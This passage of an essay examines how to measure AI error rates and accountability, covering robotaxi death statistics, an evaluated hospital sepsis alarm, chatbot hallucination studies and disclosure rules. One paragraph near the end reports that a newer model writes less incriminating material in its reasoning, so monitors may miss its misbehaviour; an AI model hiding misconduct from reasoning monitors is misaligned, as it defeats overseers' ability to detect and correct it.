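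Adding an algorithm doesn't necessarily change this. After a man released before trial in New Jersey was accused of killing Christian Rodgers, Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the state's risk score. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that she couldn't use the state's product-liability law against the foundation because the score wasn't a product under that law. The judge was immune from suit.

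Drivers answer for their mistakes more often, because insurers routinely pay claims and police investigate serious crashes. In February 2026 a driver in San Francisco hit an adult and a two-year-old crossing the street, killing the child, and police arrested the driver (SFPD, 2026). Police could not arrest a Waymo for the same thing, and critics are right that a fine paid by a company is a poor substitute for an arrest when someone has been reckless. But roughly a quarter of pedestrians killed on American roads die in hit-and-run crashes, where the driver at least tries to avoid answering for it.

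The case for human accountability is therefore strongest for driving and much weaker for hospitals and courts. This is awkward for the critics, because the evidence that machines do less harm than humans is also strongest for driving.

### Measuring accountability

Researchers could measure much of what accountability does, but they have hardly begun to do so for AI:

| Function | What to measure | People | AI |
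|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Whether the same kind of mistake becomes rarer after a penalty | Little sign that the risk of lawsuits improves medical care | Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after a recall |
| Compensation | Share of wrongly injured people who are paid, and how quickly | About 1.5% to 3% of negligently injured patients made a claim | Single cases, such as Moffatt and Cruise |
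| Explanation | Share who learn what caused the harm | Fewer than 15% of explanations satisfied patients who sued | Detailed for Cruise, none for Moffatt |
| Answering to the injured | What injured people say about how the responsible party treated them | Many who sued wanted staff or the hospital to account for themselves | No survey |

Driving is the easiest place to start. Waymo reported that its cars had been in roughly 180 crashes that injured someone by the time of its September 2026 results. Researchers could interview the people hurt in those crashes and an equal number hurt by human drivers in the same cities, matched for severity of injury and who was at fault. They would ask whether each person had been paid, how long payment took, whether they knew why the crash had happened, and whether anyone had apologised. If 60% of one group and 75% of the other had been paid, about 150 people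 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Measuring deterrence requires a longer record. California could publish each company's noncompliance notices per million miles before and after every restriction the state imposes. Analysts could then compare the change with how often human drivers reoffend after a ticket.

It is harder to test whether a company can answer to the people it injures, but hospitals have some experience. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its mistakes, apologising and offering compensation. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and similar contacts, although malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. An AI company could run a trial by offering half of the people its system injures, chosen at random, a meeting with a senior manager and the engineer who investigated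 the failure. The other half would get the usual letter and the same offer of money. If the meetings satisfied people about as well as an apology from a doctor or driver does, critics could still say that only whoever made the mistake can answer for it. No survey could settle that, but the critics would have to explain why it should matter more than the number of people hurt.

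## Counting AI errors after deployment

Often nobody knows how many people an AI system has hurt. Critics say this undermines the human-baseline objection, because the comparison needs the system's error rate in real use as well as the human one. Test scores are a poor substitute, because the cases in a test differ from the ones a hospital or city sees, and the developer may have changed the system after the test.

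To work out an error rate from real use, you need:

- the number of decisions the system made, or the miles it drove, including all the ones that went well
- a way to find out which decisions were wrong
- a system that stays the same while you count, or a record of when it changed
- somebody who has to report the figures even when they are embarrassing

Robotaxis, hospital software and chatbots each lack some of these:

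| | Robotaxis | Hospital software | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Waymo publishes its driverless miles, but other companies don't | Hospitals can log every alert, but outsiders rarely see the logs | Companies hold the conversations and publish little about them |
| Finding the errors | Easy for crashes, hard for near misses | Depends on how doctors define an illness and whom they treat | Users often don't notice them |
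| Stable system | New software, new cities and new kinds of road | New versions, and different settings at each hospital | New models every few months |
| Duty to report | Crashes but not miles | Little for software that only advises doctors | Almost none for ordinary mistakes |

### Why deaths take so long to count

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a company that recorded everything would learn little from them at first. If its cars have driven *n* miles without a death, they may be very safe or they may have been lucky. Statisticians ask how high the true death rate could be before that much luck had less than a 5% chance of happening. If *p* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the limit is where

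(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is practically equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

American drivers have about 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death before we could be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

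Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are more than that, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, and each death raises the number of miles needed:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the death rate | Miles needed to show the fleet is no worse than people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 252 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 399 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 529 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / *n* | 652 million |

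The table counts every death in a crash that involved one of the fleet's cars, whoever caused it, which is harsh on the fleet, as it was in the comparison of fatal crashes that Zipper quoted. Even so, a fleet that had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers could probably be shown to be no worse than them within about 530 million miles. Over that distance, it would have 1.3 deaths on average and an 87% chance of no more than two.

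Modest improvements are much harder to demonstrate. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive 5 billion miles before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. Luck alone could easily move the fleet's total by six or seven either way, so a gap smaller than 11 wouldn't be convincing. Even then, the fleet would have only a 50% chance of showing the difference, and raising that to 80% would take 11 billion miles.

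The gap between the two totals grows in proportion to the miles, while the effect of luck grows only with their square root. An improvement a quarter as large therefore requires at least 16 times as many miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a 5% improvement requires 215 billion miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph nearly 10,000 years. A 20% improvement requires 11 billion miles if deaths are counted, 161 million if injuries are counted, and 65 million if all reported crashes are counted.

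They concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, gave the obvious answer, a bigger fleet. By her calculation, 100 cars would need more than 12 years to cover the distance required if the fleet caused no deaths, and 10,000 cars would need six weeks. But those 10,000 cars would still need about five years to cover the 11 billion miles, and they would be on the road before anyone knew how deadly they were.

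### What a pooled total hides

All these calculations assume that the car's software stays the same over the miles counted. Suppose a company drives 250 million miles without a death but replaces its software nine times, so each version covers 25 million miles. By the rule of three, the current version's own record shows only that it kills fewer than 12 people per 100 million miles, a limit ten times the human rate. The earlier versions are still evidence, because an update usually changes only part of the software, but nobody can say exactly how much they should count.

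Injuries show the effect of an update much sooner. If a fleet has 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, the rate the insurers' institute found for Waymo, and an update doubles that rate, analysts would have an 80% chance of noticing within about 29 million miles. A company with a few hundred cars might release several more updates before its cars had driven that far.

Changes in the operating domain cause a similar problem. Suppose a fleet has 0.3 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1.5 on freeways. If a tenth of its miles are on freeways, its overall rate is 0.42. If that share later grows to half, the overall rate rises to 0.9, more than double what the old rate would predict, although the cars drive no worse on either kind of road.

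The human baseline also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. By 2024 the rate had risen to 1.19. A self-driving fleet that killed 1.12 people per 100 million miles would have been deadlier than human drivers in 2013 and safer than them in 2024.

### The sepsis alarm

Hospital software makes far more decisions than robotaxis have crashes, so there are enough cases to study, but it is hard to know which decisions were wrong. The best-studied example is an alarm for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals began using it.

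In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its area under the curve, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. In every 1,000 stays, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model raised an alarm for roughly 180 patients, of whom about 22 had sepsis, so it missed two thirds of the cases.

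The alarm should also be judged by what it added to the doctors' own work. It went off for 6,971 patients, of whom 183 had sepsis that doctors hadn't treated promptly. Staff would therefore have had to examine about 38 patients to find each one they were at risk of missing.

Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a doctor intervened. The model had learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored any score the model gave after a doctor had acted. Two honest analysts can therefore get very different error rates from the same software.

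The results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model scored from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83 in outside tests. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and those hospitals have the most to gain from a good alarm.

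*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, using scores recorded during treatment. Epic's second version did much better than the first, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and its results fit Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But if a hospital set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged would have sepsis.

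The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. The model also can't produce a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, the evaluation therefore excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis. If the model catches 60% of the rest, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there, although doctors may well have recognised the excluded patients when they arrived.

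### When the alarm changes the evidence

Once a hospital uses a sepsis alarm, it becomes harder to tell whether the alarm is right. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. An alarm might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason, and the false alarm would then count as correct. An alarm that led to treatment early enough to prevent organ failure would count as false. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated wouldn't count as having sepsis, so the figures leave out the most serious kind of uncaught error. This resembles the selective labels problem in bail.

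The researchers found that hospitals did not record more sepsis after switching to the new model. That is reassuring about the switch, but all four health systems had already been using the old alarm, so the comparison can't show how much having any alarm affects the records. Running both models silently would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on the alarm for patient care. Wong and colleagues say this kind of problem has no standard solution.

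Many hospitals don't do even the checks they could. In a 2025 analysis of a national survey, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had tested their accuracy on their own patients. Measuring errors also doesn't help patients unless someone acts on the results. In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using its first sepsis model, three years after the replacement came out.

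### Error rates from real conversations

Chatbot errors don't show up in crashes or blood cultures, so someone has to read the answers and check them. This is expensive enough that most published figures come from small samples.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real conversations and found false or unsupported content in 31.4% of 800 answers. The model contradicted known facts in 157 answers, or about 20%, and most of the other flawed answers contradicted what the user had written. The same chatbots could therefore have an error rate of 31% or 20%, depending on which errors are counted. Neither figure applies to today's models, which are considerably better.

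*K-FinHallu* (2026) is more useful because it covers a single service in actual use, a Korean financial chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as faulty in some way. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed that 224 were hallucinations. If the same proportion of the uninspected flagged answers were hallucinations, the rate across all 2,265 answers would be about 21.9%.

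That estimate assumes that the uninspected answers are like the inspected ones and that the assessors missed nothing among the answers they passed. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the uninspected answers were hallucinations and 33.1% if all of them were. There is also no human baseline, because nobody gave the same questions to call-centre staff and scored their answers the same way.

The companies that run the big chatbots could count errors much better, because they have records of the conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, with web search switched on. GPT-5 made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its answers when it reasoned before replying, compared with 22% for the older o3. This is probably the best public estimate of how often a leading chatbot misleads its users, but it is more than a year old, and OpenAI produced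 it using another AI model as the grader.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest widely released model, made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the results don't show how often Astra errs in ordinary use. They also leave out the errors that users didn't notice, which do the most harm.

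A newer method tries to predict a model's behaviour before its release. Researchers take a random sample of real conversations, replace the old model's replies with the new model's, and count how often the new replies break the rules. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared such predictions with GPT-5.4's behaviour after release. The predictions were more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content. When a category's rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, however, assuming no change was usually at least as accurate. The method is promising, but it was tested on forbidden content, and wrong answers about tax or medicine are much harder to recognise.

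OpenAI also used the method on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found that Astra got about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. It identified misbehaviour by examining the reasoning the model writes as it works. According to the same system card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the fall may reflect misbehaviour that has become harder to see.

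### What incident databases can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies heavily on news coverage. These collections are useful for showing that a kind of failure is possible, and a hospital could search one for ideas about what to test before it buys a system. A failure that turns up in several places is worth investigating.

Databases of AI incidents can't provide an error rate, because they leave out the decisions that went well. If reports of chatbot mistakes double while use triples, the number of reports per conversation has fallen by a third, but headlines would report that incidents had doubled. The number of reports also depends on what journalists find interesting. A robotaxi that hits a famous cat gets into the news, while an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects probably never learns that a model was involved.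 There is no comparable collection of the mistakes people make in the same jobs, so anyone who browses these databases sees the kind of one-sided list that Bloom complains about.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, agrees with Bloom in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). He says that officials should judge driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles rather than by a viral video, and that they need the information to do so. Officials can follow this advice only to the extent that companies provide that information.

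### People's errors are badly counted too

Defenders of AI can reply that critics are asking for an error rate that nobody has for people. Drivers fail to report about half of their crashes, and estimates of deaths from medical error vary more than tenfold. Defenders can argue that a rule against decision-makers with unknown error rates would also ban doctors.

Machines may even be easier to measure than doctors. Epic's software recorded a sepsis score for every patient every 15 minutes, whereas nobody regularly records how worried a doctor is about each patient. After the four health systems switched models, the old one kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients, which is impossible with a doctor's past and present judgment. If companies had to disclose such records, the best AI systems would probably look better than they do now,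 because critics could no longer treat missing data as a sign of danger.

This reply is right about what is possible, but logs record what a machine did, not whether it was correct. The company also usually controls the logs, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its report. If neither the machine's error rate nor the people's is known, the human-baseline objection gives no reason to prefer the machine.

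A city can learn a lot from a small trial, so it doesn't have to wait for certainty. Suppose a new robotaxi is twice as dangerous as a human driver, but nobody knows it yet. Over 25 million miles, it would cause about 0.3 more deaths than human drivers would. It would also have around 75 injury crashes, compared with 37 for human drivers, so the city would discover the problem long before it could learn anything from deaths. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for much the same reason, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. A pilot like this works only if the company has to report every injury and every mile.

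### What companies have to disclose

In late 2026, the American government still requires robotaxi companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo supports recommendations from the insurers' institute for changing this, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress.

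Requirements for other kinds of AI are weaker. Makers of medical devices have to report deaths and serious injuries to American regulators, but the law exempts some software that only advises doctors. The European Union's AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but not before December 2027. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, makes developers report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a wrong answer about a drug dose wouldn't normally count. Neither the European nor the Californian law makes companies publish how many decisions their systems made, so neither would produce an error rate. Chatbot companies' disclosures about ordinary mistakes are mostly voluntary. When OpenAI set up a web page for its safety results in 2025, it said it was sharing "a subset" of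 them, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported.

For robotaxis, the detailed monthly mileage reports described earlier would be enough. Hospitals would also need to look for cases that everybody missed. Each year, reviewers could read the records of a random sample of patients, including those whom neither the software nor a doctor had flagged. If they read 3,000 such records and found no sepsis, the rule of three would put the rate of missed cases below about one in 1,000.

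Chatbot companies could give independent auditors a random sample of conversations each month, with names removed. Checking 1,000 answers would measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Dangerous errors are rarer, and a random sample would miss most of them. If a chatbot answers 10 million medical questions a month and auditors check 3,000 without finding a dangerous answer, the chatbot could still be giving 10,000 dangerous answers a month.

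The auditors should therefore check the riskiest questions more heavily. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million monthly questions are about children's drug doses. If the auditors checked 3,000 of those and found 30 dangerous answers, they could estimate that the chatbot gives about 1,000 a month on that subject. They could then put the same 3,000 questions to pharmacists on a telephone advice line and have reviewers grade both sets of answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. If the pharmacists gave 60 dangerous answers, the chatbot would almost certainly be safer on those questions. If they gave 20, the auditors would need a larger sample to tell which was safer.
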